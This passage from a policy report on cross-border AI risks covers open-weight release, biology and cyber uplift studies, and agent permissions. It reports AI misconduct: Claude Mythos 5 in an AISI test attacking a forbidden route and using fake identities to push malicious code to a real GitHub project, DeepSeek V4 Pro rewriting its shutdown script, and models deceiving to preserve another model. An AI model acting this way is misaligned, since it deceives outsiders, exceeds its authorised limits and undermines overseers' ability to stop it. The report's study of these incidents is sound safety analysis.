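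Outsiders can do little to check that. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such rules when safety conflicts with profit.

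The tiers also account for a model's ability but not its running cost. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was slightly weaker than GLM-5.2 but nearly forty times cheaper to run. If a newly released model compared that way with the best open model, it would count as L1, even though it would let an attacker with little money make far more attempts.

Even the ranking of models depends on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be L1 on Moonshot's own cyber test, where it trailed DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but L2 or higher on AISI's new ranges, where it did better than any earlier open-weight model. A company that may choose its own test therefore has some control over which tier its model falls into.

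One remedy is to compare every new model with what people could download on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026, so that the danger added by each release doesn't become part of the baseline for the next. But the comparison would become less realistic each year, and a developer would be held responsible for abilities that its rivals had already made public. A running total for the whole industry would be fairer, but no single company can keep one, because most of the additions come from other companies.

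### The case for publishing

More than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026). The signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Many of them sell the chips or cloud services used to run open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their main security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that if most of the economy depends on a few providers of closed models, one breach or failure can affect everyone at once, and outsiders may be unable to find the fault because they can't examine the model.

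The July attack on Hugging Face supports the first argument, because safeguards on hosted models hindered the victim. Commey recounts that the company's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruding agent had done. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence private.

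But the incident shows only that defenders need a model that will work for them, not that everyone else has to have it too. Commey suggests that critical-infrastructure operators could keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own servers, or that providers could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have checked. Either would have met Hugging Face's need, but they would probably work less well for the hospital in Peru, which may never appear on a list of approved defenders drawn up in California. The letter is more persuasive about defenders like that, whom a selective programme would overlook, though they too are safer only if they use the model.

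The AI Frontiers commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) places the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they have confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Otherwise, it warns, workers and small firms will have to rent essential tools from a handful of companies. It adds that developers are not the only line of defence, since banks can block suspicious payments and laboratories can screen orders for dangerous materials.

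The August 2025 commentary rested partly on the claim that the best models gave wrongdoers "only negligible advantages". That claim no longer holds for hacking, because an open-weight model can now carry out a full simulated attack on a company network. The argument about proof is harder to dismiss, but it treats a wrong restriction and a wrong release as equally easy to correct. A government can lift a restriction when the evidence improves, but it cannot get published weights back if the confident evidence it waited for shows that the model is dangerous.

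### A price in lives

Some arguments for openness accept that it is dangerous. In the forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt expects releasing such models to cause around 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-protected closed models had that ability, but still thinks the benefits of releasing them probably outweigh the harms.

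The death toll is an average over many years without a pandemic and a rare year with one. Greenblatt uses covid-19 as a guide, putting its deaths at about 30 million, and estimates that the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. A 0.1% yearly chance of 30 million deaths averages 30,000 deaths a year. The other 70,000 must come from the chance being above 0.1% and from the possibility of worse pandemics, so the total depends heavily on guesses about rare events, as Greenblatt acknowledges.

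Open weights may also reduce the risk that far more powerful AI systems escape human control, which Greenblatt puts at roughly 30%. They let researchers outside the big companies study how models work and retrain them freely, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. If this lowers the risk even slightly, it could prevent more deaths than the models cause. But Greenblatt gives no calculation for this benefit, and grants that it would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Companies could do that without publishing any weights, at far less risk to the public.

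Greenblatt wouldn't campaign for these releases, because the deaths would be a grave harm and the benefit is uncertain, but advises people who worry most about losing control of AI not to campaign against them either. Greenblatt also describes a company's publishing such a model as "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed and representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision. The people who might die in the pandemic live all over the world, and at present they would have no more say in the decision than the hospital in Peru had over GLM-5.3.

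Greenblatt also thinks open weights would probably become harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half or copy themselves and survive without human help. That prospect already affects decisions about closed models. In November 2026, 刘 reports, Anthropic's chief executive called for a speed limit on AI's role in developing its own successors, and the company postponed training its next model until January to work on safeguards.

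### Testing before release

People who disagree about the default can still agree on some checks before publication. If a government must act, AI Frontiers' commentary would accept a requirement that leading developers arrange outside testing of their models, share the results with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and record their reasons for releasing. DeepSeek's tiers would also specify what should happen when the results are bad, which the commentary leaves to the developer.

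Commey proposes that developers write down who could misuse the model, who could defend themselves with it and how soon each group would find a substitute. Developers would also list in advance the events that should make them reconsider the release decision, such as new foreign weights, a sharp fall in running costs or proof that people are removing the safeguards. If the weights are open, reconsidering can affect only the next version.

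## Why do biological and cyber capabilities raise the stakes abroad?

Nearly all of AI companies' published safety policies name levels of biological and hacking ability that trigger extra precautions, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026). In both fields, one person with a capable model could hurt people on another continent. But diseases and cyberattacks cross borders differently, which affects how much harm they can do and how quickly people can stop it.

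### How the harm travels

Whoever starts an outbreak of a contagious disease doesn't need to pick a country to attack and can't reliably keep the disease out of their own. A criminal who wants money has little use for a weapon like that, which is one reason deliberate epidemics are much rarer than cyberattacks.

A cyberattack travels through technology that many countries share. A hospital in Peru, a port in Denmark and a bank in Kenya may all run the same operating system, so a flaw in it would expose all three. An organisation that runs a different system is safe from that flaw, though it may still suffer if its bank or electricity supplier goes down.

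| | Contagious disease | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| How it crosses borders | Infected people carry it | Attackers reach shared software over the internet |
| Who is exposed | Almost anyone without immunity | Organisations with the flawed software, and people who depend on them |
| Likely scale | Rare, but possibly millions of deaths | Frequent, mostly lost money and disrupted services |
| Speed of defence | Months or years to develop, make and distribute a vaccine | Often days to write a fix, but sometimes years until every machine has it |
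| Recovery | Survivors may recover, but deaths are permanent | Usually possible if the organisation has working backups |

Regulators approved the first covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and many poorer countries waited much longer for doses. Software makers can fix flaws far faster, and copying a fix costs almost nothing. The maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs on servers worldwide, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). A hospital in any country can install those fixes for free if its equipment still accepts updates.

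Most cyberattacks are costly but not catastrophic. In 2017, destructive software struck Ukraine and then spread to companies around the world. One of them, the Danish shipping company Maersk, rebuilt its network in about ten days and estimated its losses at up to $300 million.

To cause a global catastrophe, a cyberattack would have to cut off something people can't live without for long, such as electricity or clean water. The outage would have to last longer than emergency supplies and affect so many places at once that unaffected regions couldn't help. It could last that long if the attackers damaged equipment that takes months to replace. A two-day blackout in one city may kill people, but the country's emergency services can deal with it, whereas a blackout lasting months on several continents could kill millions.

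Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Cyber chief* that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such an attack could be very serious without meeting all those conditions. AI makes it easier to meet one of them, hitting many places at once, because an attacker who once needed a skilled team for every target could run many copies of a model instead.

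Fewer things have to go wrong for an epidemic to become catastrophic than for a cyberattack. Once a deadly disease is spreading easily, the attacker has nothing more to do. Under the three questions in the first section, a model that substantially helped someone cause a pandemic would count as a catastrophic risk even if such an attack were very unlikely, while a model that is good at hacking would count only if it made a long, widespread loss of essential services plausible.

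### Does AI help non-experts in biology?

AISI tested more than 30 leading models and reported that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of biology and chemistry, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). But someone with an expert answer could still fail to carry it out in the lab, so researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with the other resources they already have.

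The largest public laboratory trial took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Both groups spent eight weeks on five tasks that stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus, without being taught how to do them.

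Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the work. The people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The AI group also tended to get further before failing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

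The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials secretly or combine the separate tasks into one project. Real attackers would face those obstacles, but they might have more time, more training or a better model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Results look quite different when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each did the longer tasks under one of the two conditions.

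AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times appears to compare odds, so it exaggerates the change in percentages. On three of the four problem sets that experts also answered, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so evidently many participants failed to use the help available to them.

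This study also had weaknesses, since its participants knew whether they had AI, some had tested models before, and a few found published questions online. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Both studies used models from about the same period, so the tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model can analyse data or answer a question by itself, but it can't steady a novice's hands or see every mistake at the bench. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. If so, a trial of complete novices leaves out some of the people who would benefit most.

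A 1.4-fold improvement with an uncertainty range that includes no effect is harder to dismiss when one extra success could start a pandemic than it would be for an ordinary product. The risk depends on how many people would try, how much AI raises their chance of success, and how many people each success would harm. These experiments estimate only the second factor, and only for stand-in tasks with models that are now more than a year old.

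Companies have had to make decisions without better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. According to James Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out in February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The tests did not show that the models could give such help in either case.

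### From gpt-oss to Beam

OpenAI faced the same uncertainty in August 2025, when it was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss and would be unable to add safeguards later. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, as well as testing the version it planned to release, OpenAI built the most dangerous version it could by training the model further in biology and hacking. The paper assumes an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and several million dollars' worth of computing, but without the resources to build such a model from scratch.

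OpenAI then compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that it rated below its "High" danger level. The altered model did worse than o3 overall. In biology, it was roughly equal to the best open-weight models or slightly better, but it did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little biological risk, and published the weights.

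OpenAI hadn't given the rival models the same extra training. With it, they might have matched or beaten gpt-oss, so the comparison may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk. As a safeguard, OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

More capable open-weight models followed. In November 2026, the American company Reflection published Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam's performance in biology with that of 12 other open-weight models, including gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. One test contains 200 questions about routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Expert biologists who answered questions in their own fields had a median score below 33%. All 13 models scored higher. The lowest scored 43.2%, Beam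 scored 48.5%, and Kimi K3 scored 59.3%.

Reflection cautions that this test can't show whether a model would help someone complete laboratory work. It rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning it doesn't materially add to the threat compared with similar open-weight models. That may well be true, but all the models in the comparison beat the expert score on this test, so a new one can be far more knowledgeable than most biologists and still count as a small addition. The rating is little help in judging the cumulative risk described in the previous section.

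### When one country's safety depends on another's DNA suppliers

A person who gets dangerous advice from a model still needs physical materials. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, almost always for legitimate research. A supplier can check whether an order contains a dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Some governments require or strongly encourage these checks, while others leave them to the supplier.

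A developer that publishes a model can't rely only on suppliers in its own country to stop suspicious orders, because people in other countries can download the model too, and some of them may live near a supplier that doesn't make the same checks. If an outbreak followed, it could spread to the developer's country, where suppliers never had a chance to stop the order.

The dependence also works in the other direction. A government may have decided against compulsory checks when very few people knew what to order. If a foreign company then releases a model that spreads this knowledge, the decision becomes more dangerous even though nothing in that country has changed.

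Unlike a model's safeguards, DNA screening remains in place when the model's weights are published. A supplier can refuse an order whether the customer got advice from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook. But screening needs to be updated as AI improves. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) mentions that a team from the United States, Britain and Switzerland exposed weaknesses that AI had created in DNA screening and helped repair them.

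Bloomfield and colleagues explain why such cooperation is difficult in the United States. American law can treat sharing sensitive biological information with a foreign colleague as an export, even if both people are in the same San Francisco office. Getting permission may take a month or more, while companies often want to finish their safety tests within weeks. A company may therefore leave out foreign experts or test less thoroughly, and people abroad then bear some of the risk from any dangers the tests missed. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrow exemption for approved testers. They also see a benefit in the current rules, because a company that could be liable for what its model reveals to foreigners has a reason to test it carefully.

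### AISI's hardest network

Testers can watch a model carry out an entire cyberattack in a simulation, whereas no responsible biologist would attempt the equivalent test with a dangerous disease. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far, which imitates the computers of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Earlier networks contained a weak route that AISI had planted for models to find, but Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

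AISI gave three OpenAI models a goal and let them work out how to reach it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical times and costs, and *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) gives the number of runs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
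| GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July | None | – | – |

A technical fault unrelated to the test cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing and building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time. Both Astra models did original security research to get in, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

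- AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users.
- The network had automatic protection, but no security team was watching for intruders.
- A set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.
- One standard protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.

The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer possible ways in. They had no internet access. Thesis9 reports that AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks more time, better tools or human guidance could improve them.

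The security firm Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra. In its tests, the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The extra access in AISI's test may explain part of the difference.

The test matters abroad mainly because the attacks cost so little. An attacker who could get similar results against a thousand real networks would pay about $168,000 for computing, which a criminal group could easily afford. Real networks vary and many have defenders, so an attacker is unlikely to succeed twelve times out of twelve. But attackers can choose targets anywhere in the world and concentrate on the organisations with the worst security.

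*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing record numbers of fixes, but attacks had not risen comparably. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency blamed ready-made attack software combined with either cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, so organisations could have prevented much of the harm with ordinary security work.

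### One model with two sets of safeguards

Companies that host their models can give different users different access. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has different safeguards.

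The arrangement makes sense because defenders and attackers often need the same knowledge. A vaccine researcher, for example, has to understand how a disease harms people. If the provider can't tell from a question whether the person asking is honest, it can check the person's identity and employer instead.

OpenAI has made similar distinctions. According to Thesis9, it offers approved security users a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra through its Daybreak programme and continues to monitor them. OpenAI also refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

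All of this depends on the safeguards holding, because the public version of such a model still has the dangerous abilities. In one set of OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one request in twelve still got through. Monitoring may catch some of those users later. Criminals may also steal an approved customer's account or buy access from a reseller. If Anthropic ever published the weights, the distinction between Fable and Mythos would disappear.

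### Who abroad gets protection?

People can benefit from selective access without having it themselves. If an approved company finds a flaw in a widely used operating system and the maker fixes it, the hospital in Peru gets the same update as a hospital in London. The hospital in Peru might also hire a security firm that has access to Mythos. As long as the safeguards on Fable work, the hospital is also safer than it would be if attackers could use the model freely.

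This protection is weakest for software that few approved defenders care about. Suppose the hospital keeps its patient records in a program that a small company in Lima wrote fifteen years ago. A large American security firm has little reason to examine it. The hospital's technicians could try to examine it with Fable, but the safeguards might block some of the work. The hospital isn't primarily a cybersecurity organisation, and it may have no employee with the time or skill to apply for Mythos and use it well.

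Governments with strong technical agencies are better placed to defend themselves with AI. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a British government centre, run partly by the National Cyber Security Centre, that is already trying out leading models in public-sector cyber defence. A country without such an agency may depend on whatever foreign companies choose to offer its hospitals and power stations.

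These differences also affect who can make full use of the months before open-weight models catch up. The Decoder explains that AISI means defenders who can use the strongest closed models. Other defenders can install the resulting fixes but can't search their own systems for vulnerabilities with an equally capable model.

In biology, access to the model would matter less than access to what researchers make with it. A laboratory in Boston might use Mythos to design a vaccine sooner, but the vaccine could help people everywhere only if factories produced enough doses and governments shared them. A software fix can reach every country as soon as it is ready, whereas a poorer country could wait months behind richer buyers for a vaccine, even if its own scientists had been approved to use the model.

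## How can an agent authorised in one country cause harm in another?

Most of the dangers described so far begin with someone who deliberately uses a model to do harm. An agent can cause harm even when everyone involved means well, because it chooses many of its own steps and the person who gave it the task may never see them. Its permissions determine how far those steps can reach.

### Six permissions

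| Permission | What it lets an agent do | Why it matters abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Send and receive data over the internet | Most public servers are within reach, wherever they are |
| Credentials, such as passwords | Act as the person or company they belong to | The agent can change whatever that account controls |
| Spending | Buy goods, services and computing power | It can rent servers in another country |
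| Running code | Write programs and run them | One mistake can repeat thousands of times within minutes |
| Creating accounts | Join websites under new names | Strangers may take the agent for a person |
| Starting or copying agents | Pass work to more agents | The others may carry on after someone stops the first |

An agent that can run code but has no network access can damage little beyond the machine it works on. With network access, it can use the same code to act on a server in another country. Open network access may also let the agent do more than its deployer authorised, because it may be able to sign up for an email account or find a password that somebody left in a public file.

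### From Germany to Peru

Suppose a hospital in Peru uses a scanner made by a German company. One of the company's engineers asks an agent to update the software on every scanner overnight. The company has given the agent its maintenance passwords, and the underlying model runs on a provider's servers in the United States. Late evening in Germany is afternoon in Peru, where the hospital is still seeing patients. The agent installs the update, the scanner fails to restart, and the hospital has to send patients elsewhere. The hospital had agreed to remote maintenance, but nobody there knew about this request.

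Each party, and each of the three governments, had some chance to prevent this.

| Who | What they could do | Why it might not work |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer (user) | Ask for a plan and approve it first | The plan may not mention the time difference |
| Manufacturer (deployer) | Let the agent update one test scanner before the rest | Checking each step takes time the agent was supposed to save |
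| Model provider | Block the action or suspend the account | The request looks like ordinary maintenance |
| Hospital | Refuse remote changes during opening hours | Its staff may not know they can |
| Germany | Require human approval for changes to medical devices | The rule may not cover devices abroad |
| United States | Make providers monitor agents | The provider can't see the scanner or the patients |
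| Peru | Require hospitals to control remote access | It can't easily enforce rules against foreign companies |

The agent is easiest to stop before it starts, and the people who can stop it then are in Germany. Peru bears the harm but can act only at the last step. Running an open-weight model on the manufacturer's own servers would also remove the provider's check.

### The July 2026 test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a British government test in which an agent reached strangers in this way. AISI asked agents to hack a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

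AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. To measure the models' full ability, it also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. Both choices were common practice. AISI didn't tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the open internet for other purposes.

The instructions for some runs also mistakenly barred the agent from a network it needed to solve the challenge. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs.

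In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then found a machine in the test network that contacted GitHub, an American website where programmers share code. The model searched GitHub for a project that seemed to fit the challenge and chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It proposed a change containing malicious code and emailed the maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, while posing as a human.

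An outside developer opened the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers. Mythos 5 used another invented identity to vouch for the change, described the problem as an "honest mistake" and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainers never approved the code. The model was still pressing them when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

AISI's security staff discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They later counted 19 actions outside the test's limits across 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent had posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

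AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and lack of classifiers. His view of the hacking is reasonable, but the attempts to manipulate people were more surprising, since Anthropic had never seen its models do this to real people, in its own tests or in earlier incidents.

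AISI had granted the agent internet access in Britain so that it could download tools. That access also let it reach an American website and, through it, people who had never agreed to take part. AISI was both user and deployer, and Anthropic's classifiers were off, so neither of the usual outside checks on the agent was working. GitHub's sign-up checks failed too, which left only the maintainers and a helpful stranger to catch the code. If they had missed it, anyone who later installed the program could have become a victim, including a hospital in a country where nobody knew about the test.

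### Would better information have stopped it?

Anthropic and AISI each replayed the incident many times with simulated websites and no internet connection. Anthropic edited some of the replays to make clearer that real people could get hurt. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the results:

| Where the replay began | Original record | With the edits |
|---|---|---|
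| Before the attack | Model began attacking in 83% of replays | 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Model stopped by itself in 2% of replays | 5% |

Warnings helped a great deal before the attack but hardly at all once it had started. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" may explain this.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's replays from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. The researchers edited the summary that the model uses to keep track of a long task, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25.

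When the researchers asked it directly, however, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. A model can therefore pass a safety interview and still act wrongly during a long task.

The model's written reasoning often described the maintainer as a simulated character. One argument was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported continuing the attack. They suspect that training rewarded the model for conclusions that let it finish its task, but their evidence is indirect.

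Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In an earlier incident during one of Anthropic's own tests, its monitor would probably have missed the attack because Mythos 5's reasoning made the attack sound legitimate.

AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would behave the same way. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or less, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their behaviour, so they may be safer or may be better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it wrote that the responses it was getting were fake.

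When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, the reason was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. It would therefore probably have completed fewer attacks with tighter permissions and more with looser ones.

### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. The company called the model's conduct in the GitHub run "a severe form of dishonesty". It rated the run about as serious as an earlier test in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. It judged that the model strayed somewhat less from its task in the GitHub run, because it tried permitted methods first and the faulty instructions made success very difficult, but that it was more dishonest.

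Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its public model, Fable 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Those safeguards would protect strangers from an ordinary customer's agent, but not from an agent running without them, such as AISI's.

### Can people switch an agent off?

An agent causing harm abroad may do less damage if somebody can stop it quickly. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, tested whether DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro would let itself be shut down. It had the August 2026 version of the model work on tasks in an environment that also contained a shutdown script, a short program that would turn the model off when it finished.

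This test produced the rates given earlier, 40% without DeepSeek's guardrails and 12% with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, but the fee didn't depend on the results and the company couldn't change or block them.

The test shows that the model can resist shutdown and that the guardrails reduced this behaviour, but not how often the model would do it in ordinary use, or why. In 80% of the runs without guardrails, the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. The public summary also omits the number of runs, so 12% could mean 3 out of 25 or 120 out of 1,000.

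Small changes in a staged test can have large effects. Fangcun AI, another safety group in Beijing, tested the newer V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model disabled its shutdown script in 39% of tests when it was only warned that it would be stopped, and in 2% to 2.6% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In some runs, it also stopped other agents' programs to get more memory.

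Deployers can therefore reduce the problem by telling an agent to accept shutdown. They can also put the off switch where the agent has no permission to change it, unlike in Concordia's test, where the model could edit the script meant to stop it. Both precautions also work for people who run the open weights themselves, without DeepSeek's guardrails. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Concordia expects skilled attackers to get around the guardrails even when they are on.

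### From a false tip to a catastrophe

Many agent failures harm people in only one country, where the courts and police can deal with them. For example, during a test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic itself disclosed the incident, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

There is also good evidence that agents can do limited harm to outsiders, including across borders. Besides the July test, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. Anthropic's first search missed one of these cases, from January, which the company found only in August. OpenAI's models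 broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Järviniemi and colleagues also list incidents involving Meta and Google models.

Most of these incidents happened in tests with safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cause harm in everyday use. None came close to a global catastrophe. Under the three questions in the first section, the July test counts as crossing a border but not as a global decision, because the likely harm was limited.

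Agents could cause a catastrophe in two ways. First, many agents could make the same mistake. If thousands of electricity and water companies used agents built on one model, a fault in that model could affect them all in the same week, even though each agent was still under its owner's control. Second, people could lose control of agents that obtain money and computing power, copy themselves to new servers and keep operating after people try to stop them. Either would be catastrophic only if it caused something like the long, widespread loss of essential services described in the previous section.

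Researchers have seen only parts of this. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-secured simulated network, and agents in AISI's test reused accounts that another agent had left behind. In an experiment at two Californian universities, seven models each had a task that would shut down another AI model (Fortune, 2026). All seven acted to preserve the other model, using methods that included deception and copying its weights elsewhere. These abilities are worrying, but they were seen in different models and tests, and the university experiment was staged. Concordia found that V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy or improve itself.

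The evidence that such an agent could cause a catastrophe is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it could cause limited harm. It justifies precautions against agents that can copy themselves or acquire computing power, but it can't support a numerical estimate of the risk. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also notes that policymakers have no shared, practical understanding of what "loss of control" means, although California and the EU already refer to it in their rules.

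### Should rules cover permissions instead of uses?

A government could regulate what agents are permitted to do, such as creating accounts or starting other agents, rather than write separate rules for agents in hospitals, banks and schools. AISI now does something similar in its own tests, where staff have to justify giving an agent internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

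This approach is clearly better for risks that cross borders. A rule about giving a capable hacking agent open internet access would have covered the July test, which a rule for hospitals or banks would have missed. A foreign regulator would also not need to examine how a city handles benefit claims if the city's chatbot could only read a database and answer questions.

A rule about network access alone would cover too many agents, including ones that only look up train times. The danger also depends on the model, since a weak agent with open internet access may be only a nuisance. A more practical rule would cover combinations, such as strong hacking ability with open internet access and no safeguards, or the power to start new agents and pay for their computing without human approval. Regulators would have to update the list of combinations as models improved, and check what agents can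 obtain for themselves as well as what deployers grant them.

Such a rule would mostly bind organisations that obey the law. That would still be useful, because the July attack came from a government safety institute that wanted to avoid harm. The rule would do much less to stop a criminal running an open-weight agent on a rented server. The remaining safeguards would be those of the hosting company and the target.

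## What do national rules control, and where do they stop?

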